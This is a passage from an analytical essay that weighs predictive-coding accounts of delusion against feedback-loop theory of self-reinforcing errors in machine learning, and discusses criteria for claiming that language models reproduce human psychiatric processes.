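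Harding and colleagues warn that predictive coding "seems able to accommodate all possibilities". Two accounts that Parrott describes illustrate the problem. Jakob Hohwy suggests that people who expect their senses to be noisier than they are ignore corrections and drift into a private view of the world. Andy Clark suggests that people who treat prediction errors as more precise than they are adopt strange beliefs to explain them. On these accounts, delusions can come from giving prediction errors either too little weight or too much. Parrott considers this flexibility a strength, because delusions differ. But if researchers can choose either explanation after seeing the patient, the theory has predicted very little. *Predictive coding in psychopathology* also lists the direction of the disturbance as unresolved.

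Defenders can reply that the framework is a language for building models, and that individual models can fail. Circular inference could have lost to its rivals in the Fisher task, for example. Some tests of the idea that paranoid people expect too much change have already had disappointing results. Harding and colleagues propose testing their own account by disrupting the brain's slow process with a drug or a precisely timed second image. If the account is right, people should still do well in familiar situations, where a fast guess is enough, but badly in new ones.

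This is a good defence of models that specify the direction of the error in advance, but it doesn't support the broader claim that delusions are disorders of precision. Even specific theories can be hard to tell apart. Schulz and Scheuber give the example of learned helplessness, in which animals that have received inescapable shocks later fail to escape avoidable ones. Two theories predict this behaviour. The animals may have learned that their actions were useless, as researchers thought for decades, or passivity may be the default response, which animals with control learn to suppress.

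Researchers tested the two theories against each other by silencing part of the prefrontal cortex in rats that could stop the shocks by turning a wheel. The rats still learned to use the wheel, but the next day they were as passive as rats that had never had control over the shocks. This supported the second theory. Theories of delusion need similar experiments, in which rival accounts predict different results.

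### Whether feedback theory is enough

A sceptic could accept all the machine results and deny that they have anything to do with delusions, because the theory of feedback loops already explains the results. The equations for runaway error contain nothing about minds, and they suggest practical remedies such as adding real data.

Farina and Perdomo (2026) strengthen this case in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*. They prove that "no-regret" learning methods, whose average loss eventually comes close to that of the best fixed choice in hindsight, reach a stable mixture of models no matter how the data respond to predictions. They argue that this helps explain why ordinary training tends to prevent runaway loops. But a stable model can still be wrong, like the bank's in the lending example, which is stable because its predictions are right about everyone the bank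 approves.

The theory also leaves a lot to measure, because it predicts what happens at a given feedback strength, and that strength depends on details such as which words a model can use when it writes. In Hardt's idealised calculation, a language model that trains only on its own output does not change, whereas the model in Luo and colleagues' loop got much worse, partly because it discarded the least likely words when it wrote. When it could use every word, the damage at the end fell from 3.01 to 1.45 nats (the units of prediction loss).

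*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* argues that performative prediction doesn't cover agents' notes, because no outside world responds to them. This seems to change what closes the feedback loop but not the mathematics in any deep way, since the runaway condition still applies. The deflationary view is therefore mostly right about why errors grow in machines.

Psychiatry can still add ways to tell which fault an agent has. An agent that never corrects a mistake may be avoiding the evidence, like the trapped beekeepers, or seeing it without using it, like the people in the blurred-picture study. Feedback theory describes both the same way, as loops that fail to shrink an error.

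Psychiatry also has standards for deciding when a resemblance is meaningful. Schulz and Scheuber set three requirements for claiming that a machine reproduces a human psychiatric process. Researchers should compare the machine with an identical copy that did not have the experience in question, rule out other explanations, and test the proposed process against its rivals. None of the 43 studies that Schulz and Scheuber examined met all three requirements.

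One of those studies reported that GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading about traumatic events and lower after a relaxation text. Schulz and Scheuber asked models from three other developers what a person would score, and the models predicted both changes. GPT-4 may therefore have just continued the text as its training suggested. The same may be true of the simulated conversations in which a chatbot became more paranoid along with its user.

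One recommended check for a state trained into a model's weights is a "told copy", the untrained model with a description of the training in its prompt. If the told copy behaves like the trained model, the trained model's behaviour may come from pretraining text about such situations. Even a machine that passed every test would show only that a process can produce the pattern, not that it does so in patients. Such a result could still help psychiatrists decide which theory to test first.
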